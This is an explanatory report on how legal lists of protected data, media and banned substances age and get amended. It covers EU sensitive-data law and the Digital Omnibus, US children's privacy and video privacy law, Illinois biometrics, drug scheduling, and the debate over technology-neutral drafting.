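The word "revealing" caused a harder problem. Lithuanian law required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published most of each declaration online, including the name of the person's spouse or partner. One director refused to file a declaration, and the case reached the Court of Justice of the European Union. In *Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022), the court noted that a partner's name can reveal a person's sexual orientation. It added that anyone who combined the published details could build a particularly detailed picture of a person's private life.

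A name is not on the list of sensitive data, but the Court held on 1 August 2022 that the prohibition covered it. According to a passage quoted by ZWP online, a dental news site, the list includes data that can reveal a person's sexual orientation through "an intellectual operation involving comparison or deduction". The law refers to data "revealing" some traits and "concerning" others, so read literally it might protect inferences only for the first group. The law firm Wiggin explains that the Court rejected this reading because it would have treated some kinds of sensitive data differently from others.

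The ruling greatly extended what companies have to check. Van Bael & Bellis' *CJEU Adopts Broad Interpretation of Special Personal Data* warned clients that deleting a database's sensitive fields might no longer be enough, because other fields could act as proxies. It added that such inferences are especially hard to eliminate in machine learning. The Court went further in October 2024, when it held that an online order for medicines sold only in pharmacies is health data, even though the customer may be buying them for somebody else.

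Legally, the entry always covered inferences. European regulators had said as early as April 2011 that the list included data from which someone could infer sensitive information. But in 2013 Michal Kosinski, David Stillwell and Thore Graepel showed that a simple statistical model could tell gay men from heterosexual men in 88 percent of cases, using only their Facebook likes. In 2018 José González Cabañas, Ángel Cuevas and Rubén Cuevas estimated that Facebook had labelled 73 percent of its users in the EU with advertising interests connected to sensitive traits. Some of those labels were surely wrong, and a person can be interested in a religion without belonging to it. Still, it is hard to believe that the prohibition was working as intended while advertisers could select people this way.

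### The amendments of 2025 and 2026

The Commission came close to reversing the 2022 ruling. In November 2025 a draft leaked of its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to many digital laws. According to Gibson Dunn's *EU Digital Omnibus Package*, the draft would have given special protection only to data that "directly reveal" a listed trait. PYMNTS reported that it excluded anything learned through an "intellectual operation involving comparison, cross-referencing, collation or deduction", which is almost the same phrase the Court used to reach the opposite result.

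The Ada Lovelace Institute (2025), a British research body, illustrated the effect with a courier company that tracks its employees' work phones and notices that one of them regularly visits a health clinic at lunchtime. Under the draft, the company's guess about that employee's health would have lost its special protection. Verfassungsblog (2025), a forum for constitutional lawyers, criticised the draft but conceded that the existing rule's term "revealing" is difficult to apply when AI can make any piece of data relevant. The Commission removed the change before publishing its proposal on 19 November. Newman (2025) reported in *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments* that Anu Talus, who chairs the EU's board of data protection authorities, was "quite relieved".

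The published proposal leaves the list unchanged and adds two exceptions to the GDPR's existing ten. One would allow biometric checks of a claimed identity when the person keeps sole control of the data, as with a fingerprint template stored on a phone. The other concerns AI developers, who pick up mentions of people's illnesses and politics when they collect huge amounts of text. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, describes this exception as covering developers who do not aim to process such data but end up with some anyway.

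The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a negotiating draft from May 2026, would require a developer to take measures to avoid collecting sensitive data. If the developer still found such data in its training data or model, it would have to erase them. If erasure were impossible or took manifestly disproportionate effort, for instance because the model would need re-engineering, the developer would have to stop the model from using the data in its outputs and keep them from third parties. It would also have to document these measures and check them regularly. Sensitive data that users type into a finished system would not qualify for the exception.

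In comments circulated by the Council of the EU, Latvia objected that an exception for a single technology would undermine the GDPR's technological neutrality. The ten existing exceptions describe purposes and circumstances, such as medical care or a legal claim. The new one would depend on the AI Act's definition of an AI system, so part of the data protection law would become outdated if that definition did.

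The governments settled their position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). It keeps both exceptions, with additional safeguards. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reported the next day that Parliament had not yet agreed its own position. If the Commission's proposal counts as an official finding that the prohibition covers too much, that finding came 30.1 years after the 1995 list, or 9.6 years after the GDPR. Latvia's objection shows that the finding is disputed.

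A narrower change has already become law. The Commission proposed a separate regulation on AI on the same day, and *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) dates its adoption to 8 July 2026, less than eight months later. The regulation provides a legal basis for using sensitive data to detect bias in AI systems, since a developer can hardly tell whether a system disadvantages an ethnic group without knowing who belongs to it. Parliament approved it by 423 votes to 57, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Legal basis for processing special categories of personal data for bias detection*.

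### The Council of Europe's list

The EU's list follows an earlier one from the Council of Europe, a separate organisation with a much larger membership, which opened a data protection treaty for signature on 28 January 1981. Under Article 6, states may allow computers to process data on racial origin, political opinions, religious or other beliefs, health, sexual life and criminal convictions only if their law provides appropriate safeguards. According to the official commentary, the danger usually depends on how people use data rather than on what the data contain, but these few kinds are exceptions. The commentary also says that the list is not exhaustive and that states can add to it.

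The treaty's expert committee proposed adding genetic and biometric data in November 2012, 31.8 years after the treaty opened for signature and less than a year after the Commission's proposal. The member governments adopted the revision 5.5 years later, on 18 May 2018. The revised treaty takes effect only once 38 states have ratified it, and by mid-2025 it was still a few short.

The revision treats inference differently from the EU's Court. It covers personal data processed "for the information they reveal" about ethnic origin, beliefs, health and so on. In the commentary's example, an employer who uses surnames to run a payroll is not processing sensitive data, but somebody who sorts them by linguistic origin to find out people's ethnicity is. This comes close to turning a list of data types into a list of uses. It avoids the problem that any data might reveal something sensitive, but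 officials must now establish what the user was trying to learn.

### Children's data in the United States

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of October 1998 forbids websites and online services aimed at children under 13 to collect personal information from them without a parent's verifiable consent. It is a condition, though a demanding one. Congress listed names, home addresses, e-mail addresses, telephone numbers and Social Security numbers, and let the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, add any other identifier that allows someone to contact a particular person. The FTC has used this power three times:

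| In force | Main additions to the list | Length of review |
|---|---|---|
| April 2000 | Cookies and similar identifiers, but only when linked to information that identifies the child; photographs combined with contact information | First rule |
| July 2013 | Identifiers that recognise a user across websites, even without a name; photographs, video and audio of a child; precise location; user names that work as contact details | 2.7 years (April 2010 to December 2012) |
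| June 2025 | Biometric identifiers, such as faceprints and gait patterns; government identifiers, such as passport numbers | 5.5 years (July 2019 to January 2025) |

The FTC also reviewed the rule in 2005 and 2006 and kept it unchanged. Smartphones then gave children cameras and location sensors, and advertisers learned to track a device without knowing its owner's name. The agency documented these gaps in the rule in its proposal of September 2011, 11.9 years after it issued the first rule. It closed them 1.3 years later, which was less time than it had spent asking for comments and drafting the proposal.

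The 2013 list's new entry covering audio recordings soon proved too broad. A child who asks a smart speaker a question sends it a recording, so on a strict reading, the company needed a parent's consent before the child could speak to the device. In October 2017, 4.8 years after adopting the entry, the FTC announced that it would take no action against companies that used a recording only in place of typed words and deleted it at once. It wrote this exception into the rule itself in January 2025, more than seven years later.

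By the time the FTC proposed its latest revision in December 2023, several commenters had asked it to add inferred data to the list. The FTC declined because the Act covers information collected from a child, and a company's later inferences do not come from the child. It decided that only Congress could deal with the problem. Inferences are covered only if the company combines information from the child with one of the listed identifiers.

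### Video cassettes

The Video Privacy Protection Act of 1988 looks like the list most likely to fail. According to *Blockbuster-era law governing privacy of video rentals gets a fresh look* (Kunzelman, 2026), a video shop clerk had given a reporter the titles of 146 films rented by Robert Bork, then a Supreme Court nominee. Congress responded by forbidding any "video tape service provider" to disclose what its customers watched unless they consented. The Act defines such a provider as a business that rents, sells or delivers "prerecorded video cassette tapes or similar audio visual materials".

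The last four words allowed the Act to cover streaming. In August 2012, 23.8 years after enactment, the streaming company Hulu argued in a California court that the Act covered only physical objects. The judge disagreed, reasoning that Congress wanted to protect information about what people watch, whatever the format. Courts have generally followed this reading. However, the Ninth Circuit held in March 2025 that the Act does not apply to cinemas, because showing a film to an audience is not renting, selling or delivering it.

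Congress has amended the Act for the internet once, in 2012, with what EPIC's *SCOTUS to Hear Case Over Proper Scope* (2026) calls the "Netflix Amendment". It let customers consent online and in advance, so that Netflix users could share their viewing on Facebook, but left the reference to cassettes unchanged.

Courts now also disagree about who counts as a "consumer" under the Act, which defines the term as a renter, purchaser or "subscriber of goods or services from a video tape service provider" (DLA Piper, *Supreme Court to Clarify Meaning of “Consumer” Under VPPA*). In 1988 it was clear who a video shop's customers were. In October 2015, 26.9 years after enactment, the Eleventh Circuit held that a man who watched cartoons on a free app without an account was not a subscriber. This was the first appeals court ruling to leave a typical modern viewer unprotected. Other courts have read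 the term more broadly.

Michael Salazar's case has taken this dispute to the Supreme Court. Salazar subscribed to a newsletter from a sports website owned by Paramount and watched videos on the site. He alleges that the site's Meta Pixel, a piece of tracking code, reported his viewing to Facebook while he was logged in to Facebook (Faegre Drinker's *From Blockbuster to Browser*). According to Baker Botts' *Supreme Court to Take On Definition of Consumer Under VPPA*, the Sixth and D.C. Circuits protect only subscribers to video material, while the Second and Seventh protect subscribers to anything a video provider offers, including a newsletter.

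The Supreme Court had never interpreted the Act when it accepted the case on 26 January 2026 (JD Supra, *U.S. Supreme Court to Decide Major Privacy Case*). It heard argument on 14 October. Justice Kagan called the wording "relatively clear", and Ford (2026), in *The Supreme Court Is Leaning Toward a Digital Privacy Victory*, read the hearing as favourable to Salazar. A decision is due by the summer of 2027.

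Even if Salazar won, courts would still disagree over what counts as "personally identifiable information". The First Circuit includes data that a company can foresee the recipient could link to a person. The Second, Third and Ninth include only data that an ordinary person could use to identify the viewer. In May 2025 the Second Circuit dismissed a case about the same Meta Pixel because an ordinary person could not read the code it sent, although Facebook could. Much of the viewing data traded today fails this ordinary-person test, which a clerk's handwritten list of films would easily meet.

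### Fingerprints and faces in Illinois

Illinois passed its Biometric Information Privacy Act on 3 October 2008, after a company that let shoppers pay by fingerprint went bankrupt and customers worried about who would buy its records. The Act's closed list of biometric identifiers covers retina and iris scans, fingerprints, voiceprints, and scans of hand or face geometry, and the Act expressly excludes photographs and physical descriptions. It allows companies to collect an identifier on the condition that they first obtain a written release, but prohibits them from selling or otherwise profiting from one even with consent.

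Companies that recognised faces in users' photographs argued that the Act's exclusion of photographs protected them. Federal courts rejected this from 2015 onwards, holding that measurements taken from a photograph can still be a scan of face geometry. Facebook settled for $650 million. After a court allowed a separate claim for every scan of the same finger, the legislature amended the Act in August 2024 to limit damages. The amendment also accepted electronic signatures but left the list of identifiers unchanged.

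The Illinois list still omits walk, heartbeat and typing rhythm, all of which software can use to recognise people. The GDPR avoids this problem by defining biometric data through "physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics", and the FTC did so by introducing its 2025 list with "such as". No court or official body appears to have documented a harmful use that the Illinois list failed to cover, perhaps because private companies still rely mostly on fingers, faces and voices.

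### Information or inference

| List or entry | Type of rule | Adopted | First misfit | Years | Correction | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe: no genetic or biometric data | Condition | January 1981 | November 2012 | 31.8 | May 2018, not in force by mid-2025 | 5.5 to adoption |
| EU: no genetic data | Prohibition with exceptions | October 1995 | January 2012 | 16.3 | April 2016 | 4.3 |
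| EU: "revealing", too broad for AI training | Prohibition with exceptions | October 1995 | November 2025, disputed | 30.1 | Proposed | Open |
| Children's rule: first list | Condition | November 1999 | September 2011 | 11.9 | December 2012 | 1.3 |
| Children's rule: voice recordings | Condition | December 2012 | October 2017 | 4.8 | FTC policy October 2017; rule January 2025 | 0; 7.2 |
| Children's rule: no biometric identifiers | Condition | December 2012 | December 2023 | 11.0 | January 2025 | 1.1 |
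| Video Act: "similar audio visual materials" | Condition | November 1988 | None found | About 38, still counting | None needed | – |
| Video Act: "subscriber" | Condition | November 1988 | October 2015, disputed | 26.9 | Supreme Court case pending | Open |
| Illinois: biometric identifiers | Condition; sale prohibited | October 2008 | None found | More than 18 | None needed | – |

Naming information instead of devices seems to have helped individual entries last. All the European entries of 1995 are still in force in nearly the same words, whereas the FTC had to rework its entries on cookies and voice recordings, which describe technical forms of data. But most of the lists still needed new kinds of data added within 11 to 17 years. Naming information was also not the only way to last, since the Video Act names a device that is now obsolete and still works because of a catch-all clause.

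The European list looks more durable than it was because companies can infer sensitive data from other data. Research doesn't count as an official finding here, but if the failure of "revealing" were dated to Kosinski's 2013 results, the entry would have lasted 17.4 years instead of 30. Officials knew about the problem, since European regulators described it in 2011 and the FTC considered it but did not act on it. The Illinois list suggests that inference explains only part of the long lifetimes. It has no documented misfit either, even though it covers fingerprints, which a company has to measure and cannot deduce from shopping habits.

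Consent may explain more of why officials record fewer failures in data lists than in export controls. An exporter whose computer exceeds a limit needs a licence from officials, whereas a website that wants listed data can often just ask its visitors to click a button. Justice Kagan told Paramount's lawyer that getting consent was "Easy enough. People do it every day." Companies that can satisfy a rule this easily have little reason to complain that it is outdated. AI developers cannot ask the millions of strangers whose words they collect, and the Commission proposed an exception for them within three years of ChatGPT's release.

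## How to compare amendment routes and general wording

How long a known fault stays in a list depends partly on who may change it. The European Parliament and the member states must both agree before AI developers get their exception in EU data protection law, whereas the FTC added biometric identifiers to the children's privacy rule on its own authority. Legislators can also try to avoid the need for corrections by wording a ban generally enough to cover future developments. Drug law is the best place to test that idea, because chemists have spent decades designing drugs that fall outside lists of banned substances.

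### Correction lags by route

The table sorts the corrections dated so far by *amendment route*, the procedure that changed a list or its accepted meaning. It adds one new case, a 9.1-year lag under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking.

| Route | Lags in years | Who can block it | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary legislation | 1.0, 1.8, 2.0, 3.4, 4.3, 7.0; three gaps open for more than five | A committee, either chamber, a group of member states | The bill dies without a vote |
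| Emergency legislation | 0.05 | In theory the same people | A narrow fix that nobody revisits |
| Delegated amendment | 0 to 3.1; 7.2 for one change of wording | Courts, or a legislature that imposes conditions | Informal promises replace new rules |
| Treaty consensus | 5.3; 5.5 to adoption | Any member | States act separately |
| Reinterpretation | 0, 0.2, 9.1 | A higher court | A later ruling reverses the reading |
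| Expiry or repeal | About 18 for the scanner rule, counted from the end of analogue service | Anyone who controls the agenda | Dead rules stay, or temporary ones never end |

The six corrections completed by ordinary legislation had a median lag of 2.7 years. Three other gaps remain open. Congress has not extended the scanner ban to newer mobile services or rewritten the definition of an autodialer, and the EU's old rules still govern edited plants. Including these gaps raises the median to 4.3 years. The median for twelve corrections by agencies is 0.6 years, or 0.9 if the FTC's exception for voice recordings counts only from the date it entered the rule.

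The difference overstates how much faster agencies correct faults than legislatures do. Agencies often document a fault in the same proposal that would correct it, so the measured delay starts late. Legislatures also tend to delegate the questions that experts can settle and keep the ones that divide voters.

Two cases allow a fairer comparison. The FCC corrected one of the two faults that the House Committee found in the scanner ban, and Congress left the other in place. Authorities used several routes in turn to control the stimulant mephedrone. The EU's early warning system for new drugs first recorded it in March 2008. Britain banned it in April 2010, 2.1 years later, by an order that ministers proposed and Parliament approved. EU governments agreed in December 2010 to require a ban in every member state, and the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) listed it temporarily in October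 2011. The United Nations added it to a treaty list in March 2015, 7.0 years after the EU first recorded it. The drug reached countries at different times, which explains some of the American delay but not the UN's.

### How each route works

In the EU, normally only the Commission can propose a law. The Parliament and the Council then have to agree on one text, usually in *trilogues*, closed negotiations among the three institutions. They held 973 trilogues between 2019 and 2024 and adopted 86 percent of proposals at first reading, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Adoption of OLP acts* (2025). Laws adopted at first reading took 17 months on average, and those that needed a second reading took 39 months (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2024).

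These averages count from the Commission's proposal and cover only completed procedures. The regulation on edited plants has already taken 41 months, and the proposed replacement for the EU's rules on unsolicited messages will never be counted, because the Commission abandoned it after eight years. A forecaster can use the 17-month figure for a proposal that already exists and has broad support, but not for a fault that somebody has only just noticed.

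An American bill must pass both chambers in identical form within a two-year Congress, or its supporters have to start again. Committee chairs can block it by not holding a vote, and most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate. Only a few percent of bills become law. But Congress can close a gap in the law quickly if it is already working on a suitable bill. In April 1986 a satellite pirate calling himself Captain Midnight interrupted a film on HBO to protest about the channel's price. Finnegan (2024), in *The Technology Canon*, recounts that prosecutors could charge him only with a misdemeanour, transmitting without a licence. Congress was already working on an electronic privacy bill, and within six months the new Act made interfering with a satellite a felony.

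Emergency legislation follows the same steps, except that party leaders agree to cut the debate short. Britain's cloning Act of 2001 took 19 days. These bills rarely fail because few politicians want to be seen defending a gap in the law, but the drafters deal only with what alarmed people. Follow-up is also weak. *Review clauses in EU legislation* (Hahnkamper-Vandenbulcke, 2024) examined 37 EU emergency measures from the years of the pandemic and the war in Ukraine and found that 28 contained no duty to review them.

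For a delegated amendment, an American agency usually publishes a proposal, collects comments, answers them and issues a final rule, which opponents can challenge in court. In 2009 GAO found that 16 such rules had taken about four years on average, ranging from one year to almost 14. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, calls this *ossification*. Agencies face so many required analyses and likely lawsuits that they avoid making rules and rely on guidance and informal enforcement instead. The FTC's long-delayed exception for voice recordings fits the description.

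Scholars dispute how widespread ossification is. Jason and Susan Yackee examined American rulemaking from 1950 to 1990 and found that agencies kept issuing many rules, often fairly quickly. Both accounts fit the export controls, where regulators updated the numbers quickly but were slow to adopt new measures. Congress can also slow an agency deliberately, as it did with the 180-day wait for computer limits.

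In the EU, the Parliament or the Council can veto a delegated amendment, usually within two months. The EU moved its drug list to this procedure in November 2017. The Commission can now add a substance itself, and member states then have six months to ban it. Legislators took 4.2 years to approve this faster procedure.

Removing single-country vetoes prevents deadlock over treaty lists, but the lists still change slowly. The UN's Commission on Narcotic Drugs decides by vote, unlike the Wassenaar members. Mephedrone took almost five years after the British ban to reach the UN's list, because the World Health Organization first had to assess it and the Commission normally votes once a year.

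Courts can reinterpret a law without an amendment when a dispute reaches them, and regulators can do so by announcing a new reading. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act shows how long this can take. Congress passed it in 1986 to punish people who broke into government and financial computers, and in 1996 extended it to almost any machine connected to the internet. The Act also punishes anyone who "exceeds authorized access". Once office computers were common, employers and prosecutors could argue that an employee who checked personal e-mail against company policy was committing a federal crime. The Ninth Circuit rejected that reading in April 2012, but other appeals courts had accepted it. The Supreme Court settled the question in June 2021, in the case of a police officer who had looked up a licence plate for private reasons. It held, by six votes to three, that people exceed their access only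 by obtaining information they are not entitled to, whatever their motive.

Judges also lack an agreed method for such cases. Finnegan notes that judges who follow the legislature's purpose must guess what legislators would have thought about something they could not imagine, while judges who follow the words' ordinary meaning when the law was enacted find that the new thing had no meaning then. Finnegan proposes that judges ask which problem, or "mischief", the statute was meant to solve, and focus on what a technology does instead of how it works inside.

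Courts can also disagree until the legislature steps in. Friedman's *Does Technology Require New Law* describes American judges deciding whether a program stored on a chip was a "writing" that copyright could protect. Some said no, following a 1908 ruling on player-piano rolls. Congress settled the question in 1980 by adding computer programs to copyright law under the existing rules for books.

### Review and expiry clauses

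Legislators who expect a list to become outdated can require reviews of it in the law. Hahnkamper-Vandenbulcke counted 240 acts that the EU adopted by its ordinary procedure between January 2022 and September 2024. Of these, 178 included some duty to monitor, report or review, and 150 required a full review or evaluation. Most of the 150 scheduled the first review or evaluation for three to five years after the act began to apply. Forty scheduled it after only two years, although the Commission thinks collecting enough data takes three or four.

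Hahnkamper-Vandenbulcke did not trace whether the reviews led to any amendments, and no EU-wide figure seems to exist. American evidence suggests that a duty to review does little by itself. In 2007 GAO examined more than 1,300 federal agency reviews of existing rules and found that those required by statute most often changed nothing, while those that agencies chose to conduct led to changes more often. In 2014 it found that over 90 percent of 246 completed analyses led agencies to revise, clarify or repeal rules. The agencies had picked most of the rules themselves, presumably because they already wanted to change them. Some of the FTC's reviews of the children's rule led to changes and others did not.

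An *expiry clause* is stronger because the rule ends unless somebody acts. A US federal law of September 1994, for example, banned certain semi-automatic firearms by name, and others if they combined a detachable magazine with at least two listed features, such as a bayonet mount. Manufacturers removed the features and sold otherwise similar rifles. The ban expired after ten years, and Congress did not renew it. Supporters of gun control had wanted a better list but ended up with none, because an expiry clause favors people who are content to let the rule lapse.

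An outdated rule with no expiry date can keep an outdated technology in use. Lior's *Video Killed the Radio Star* attributes the fax machine's survival in American health care and finance partly to organisational inertia and partly to old legislation and how agencies and companies interpret it. This burdens patients who own no fax machine, and they have less influence over the rules than the hospitals that already have one.

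### Drug lists and their substitutes

Drug laws traditionally list banned molecules by name. A chemist can move or replace a group of atoms in a listed drug to make a different molecule with a similar effect, which people may then sell until it is listed too. The EU's early warning system recorded 24 new drugs in 2009, 41 in 2010, 73 in 2012 and 101 in 2014. The number fell to 66 in 2016, stayed between 41 and 55 a year from 2017 to 2022, dropped to 26 in 2023 and rose to 47 in 2024. By then the EU's drugs agency was monitoring more than 1,000 substances.

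Some of these drugs were failed medicines or had other origins, and better laboratories find more of them, so the counts do not measure evasion exactly. The fall after 2014 also has several possible causes. China, the source of much of the supply, banned 116 substances in October 2015, and several European countries closed the shops that sold "legal highs". Even so, none of the lists examined earlier faced close to a hundred potential substitutes in a single year.

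**Temporary listing.** In October 1984, Congress gave the Attorney General the power to list substances temporarily. The DEA, which exercises this power, must find an imminent hazard to public safety and give 30 days' notice, but it can postpone most of the usual scientific and medical evaluation. A temporary listing now lasts two years and can be extended for a third. Britain introduced a similar power in 2011, with each listing limited to 12 months.

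Calls to American poison centres allow a rough before-and-after comparison. In October 2011 the DEA temporarily listed three stimulants sold as "bath salts", one of them mephedrone. Calls about bath salts fell from about 6,100 in 2011 to 2,700 in 2012 and 1,000 in 2013, then stayed low. The agency listed five synthetic cannabinoids, chemicals that imitate the effects of cannabis, in March 2011, and Congress added five families of them in July 2012. Calls about synthetic cannabinoids fell from about 7,000 in 2011 to 2,700 in 2013, then climbed to about 7,800 in 2015. Many of the new products contained cannabinoids from outside the five families.

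There was no control group, individual states were banning the same drugs, and the calls measure poisonings, not use. Still, similar bans introduced in the same year were followed by a lasting fall in calls about one group of drugs but only a pause for the cannabinoids, most likely because chemists had many more workable substitutes for them.

**Chemical families.** A *family definition* describes a chemical skeleton and the changes people might make to it, so one entry can cover thousands of molecules. Britain's 1977 definition covered MDMA (ecstasy) about ten years before the drug became popular in British clubs. But chemists can get around a definition by changing the skeleton. Germany banned two large families in November 2016, one of them synthetic cannabinoids, and within months sellers were offering a cannabinoid with a different skeleton. Germany widened its definitions in July 2019.

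The best-documented family ban concerns fentanyl, a powerful opioid. Producers were selling variants faster than the DEA could list them, so in February 2018 the agency temporarily banned every substance related to fentanyl through any of five kinds of chemical change. GAO found that police and laboratory reports of such variants fell from 7,058 in the two years before the order to 787 in the two years after it, a drop of nearly 90 percent. The American order cannot explain the whole drop, because China also banned fentanyl-type drugs as a class in May 2019.

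The ban largely removed the incentive to invent new fentanyls, but not the demand for opioids. American overdose deaths involving synthetic opioids rose from about 28,500 in 2017 to 36,400 in 2019. Most of these deaths involved ordinary fentanyl, which was already illegal. Producers also turned to nitazenes, an unrelated group of opioids. All seven new opioids that the EU's system recorded in 2024 were nitazenes. Britain banned the group in January 2025, and China did so in July.

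The definition was also too broad. Early government tests found that most of the fentanyl variants examined acted as opioids but a few did not, and researchers complained that the strictest category of control made it hard to look for medicines, including antidotes. Each time the temporary order neared expiry, Congress had to reconsider it, but usually extended it again while arguing over these objections and over prison sentences. In July 2025, 7.4 years after the DEA's order, Congress made the ban permanent and eased some of the rules for researchers.

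The United States has had a catch-all clause for drugs, the analogue law, since October 1986. It treats a substance as banned if its chemical structure is "substantially similar" to that of a listed drug, it has or is claimed to have a similar effect, and the seller intends people to consume it. In theory, this should have made most later listings unnecessary.

Chemists disagree about when two structures are substantially similar, and no official measure exists. In 1992 a federal court in Colorado dismissed charges over one substance because the law was too vague as applied to it. The government's own chemists had disagreed about whether it was similar enough to a controlled drug. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled in *McFadden v. United States* that prosecutors must also show that the defendant knew the substance was controlled, or knew the features that made it an analogue. A conviction does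 not add the substance to a list, so the next prosecutor has to prove the similarity again. The DEA has therefore continued to list drugs by name.

**The British general ban.** The Psychoactive Substances Act became law in January 2016 and took effect that May. It bans the supply of any substance that affects a person's mental functioning or emotional state by stimulating or depressing the central nervous system. This would include coffee and beer, so the Act exempts caffeine, alcohol, nicotine, food and medicines. It therefore lists exceptions rather than banned substances. Possession remains legal outside prisons.

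The Act required a review within 30 months, and the Home Office published it in November 2018. The review compared drug use, sales and harm before and after the ban, again without a control group. More than 300 shops had closed or stopped selling the drugs. The share of people aged 16 to 24 who had used one in the past year fell from 2.6 to 1.2 percent in the first year of the ban. Street dealers took over part of the trade, and use among homeless people and prisoners continued. Registered deaths in England and Wales involving new psychoactive substances fell from 123 in 2016 to 61 in 2017, then rose to 125 in 2018.

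Ireland's similar ban of August 2010 gave comparable results. Doctors at a Dublin treatment service for adolescents found that the share of their patients who had recently used these drugs fell from 82 to 28 percent within a year. The service was small, and because Ireland had also banned many of the drugs by name that May, the study cannot separate the effect of the general ban from that of the list.

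The British wording soon led to disputes. In August 2017 two trials over nitrous oxide, or laughing gas, collapsed because experts said the gas was a medicine and therefore exempt. The Court of Appeal rejected that argument in October. The government's advisers said that "poppers", inhaled drugs that relax blood vessels, fell outside the Act because they affect the brain only indirectly, but in 2018 the Court of Appeal held that an indirect effect is enough. In November 2023 the government put nitrous oxide on the traditional list after all, which made possession for its psychoactive effects a crime.

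General wording reduced the number of corrections. Parliament has not had to amend the British definition for each new molecule, and the fentanyl definition replaced a long series of individual listings. But much of the work moved to the courts, and governments kept their lists for the drugs they cared about most. The general ban also worked better against shopkeepers, who had sold these drugs openly because they were legal, than against people who were already willing to break the law.

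### The argument over technology-neutral drafting

Drug law is one case of a wider dispute about whether statutes should name technologies at all. Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, tests the usual advice to use technology-neutral wording against an imaginary rule requiring anti-lock brakes in all cars. Legislators could easily allow other braking systems by requiring cars to stop within a certain distance on a wet road. But that wording would still exclude a future car that stopped slowly and bounced harmlessly off whatever it hit. The only wording that would cover every possible invention is something like "All must act so as to preserve human life", which would give car manufacturers no guidance.

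Bennett Moses therefore recommends that a law state the most general goal that still tells people what to do, and leave the details to an agency that can revise them. Bert-Jaap Koops similarly argued in *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?* (2006) that legislators should generalize beyond particular technologies only as far as people can still tell what the law requires.

The record mostly supports them. The entries on artificial voices and electronic mail have outlasted the narrower autodialer definition, though neither is as abstract as "do not annoy people by telephone". The British drug ban is more abstract than either entry, and it needed a list of exemptions from the start and a Court of Appeal ruling within 18 months.

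The institutional half of the advice is now less useful in the United States because Bennett Moses relied on *Chevron*, a 1984 doctrine under which courts accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear statute. This let a regulator settle doubts without waiting for a lawsuit. The Supreme Court overturned the doctrine in June 2024, but an agency can still revise its own rules where Congress has clearly given it the power, as with the children's data list.

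Ohm (2025), in *Focusing Privacy Law*, argues that because the agencies have been weakened, legislatures should write narrower laws and settle more of the details themselves, so that agencies can concentrate on enforcement. Ohm also expects narrow bills to attract less lobbying than a general privacy law, which Congress has failed to pass for more than a decade. *The Argument Against Technology Neutral Surveillance Laws* (Ohm, 2010) defended naming technologies for a different reason. When police adopt a technology that a surveillance law doesn't name, the legislature has to decide whether to give them the new power, whereas a neutral law extends that power without a vote.

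This is a good argument about democracy, but lawmakers often do not look again, or look and fail to act, as the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 shows. The Act distinguishes between kinds of messages and ways of storing them, as Ohm would want. Brookings' *It's time for Congress to update a 40-year-old surveillance law* describes the Act as "sorely in need of an update". Cooper (2026), in *Harmonizing ECPA to Close Gaps and Increase Statutory Coherence*, proposes four limited reforms instead of a complete rewrite and favors technology-neutral rules. Even a unanimous House vote did not remove the 180-day limit on protection for stored messages. An obsolete entry gives the legislature a reason to act, but the legislature has no scheduled time to review it unless the entry has an expiry date.

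Ohm and Bennett Moses disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Ohm's recent proposals are narrow in subject but aren't limited to particular techniques. They would protect a sensitive kind of information, as the Illinois biometrics law does, or govern a particular use, such as automated decisions about people, regardless of who does it or what equipment they use. The Illinois list has lasted, which is some evidence that a focused law can be durable.

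Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, also favours rules for particular sectors over one law for all AI, but warns about closed lists. Most discrimination statutes protect listed characteristics, such as skin colour. A company can use an AI system to sort customers into new groups that match none of them, and still treat poorer people worse. A law can therefore cover a single sector without limiting protection to a narrow list of characteristics.

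Dickinson would rather have fewer special laws of any kind, arguing that the law of fraud, negligence, property and contract already covers most of the harm that new technology does. Courts can apply that law case by case once the facts are known. Legislators, by contrast, have to guess how a technology will develop, and they rely on the companies they mean to regulate for advice. Dickinson's example is California's 2018 privacy law, which legislators rushed through to head off a ballot initiative and which industry lobbyists helped to soften.

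Part of the argument rests on the economics of *rules* and *standards*. A rule, such as a posted speed limit, takes more work to write than a standard, such as "drive at a reasonable speed", because legislators must decide everything in advance, but it is easier to follow and apply. Dickinson argues that standards suit fast-changing technology because the decision can wait until somebody knows the facts.

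The scanner ban gives this view some support, because prosecutors relied mainly on a generally worded statute in eavesdropping cases. But suing for damages works best when an identifiable person has suffered enough harm to make a case worthwhile. Congress set a fixed sum for each unlawful robocall because hardly anyone would sue over the actual loss, and no private person could have sued to stop a chip shipment to a foreign weapons laboratory. Bans that aim to prevent something irreversible also cannot rely on a remedy that comes afterwards. In 2001, nobody in Britain wanted to wait until a cloned child was born to decide whether cloning was wrongful.

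Dickinson also presents the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act as a warning against special laws for new technology, but it is at least as good a warning against vague laws. The Act's problems came from its flexible wording about authorisation, not from naming a technique that later disappeared. Judges were free to refine that wording case by case, but the courts took 35 years to agree on what it meant. In the meantime, people could not know whether breaking an employer's computer policy was a crime.

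Vagueness is riskiest where the penalty is severe, because courts may refuse to enforce a criminal law that people cannot understand. Montana replaced its daytime speed limit for cars with a duty to drive reasonably in December 1995, and three years later its Supreme Court struck the duty down as too vague. Drafters who choose general wording to avoid obsolescence take on this risk instead, and vagueness can cause problems sooner than obsolescence would. The first serious defeat for the American analogue law came after about six years, roughly half as long as the autodialer definition lasted.

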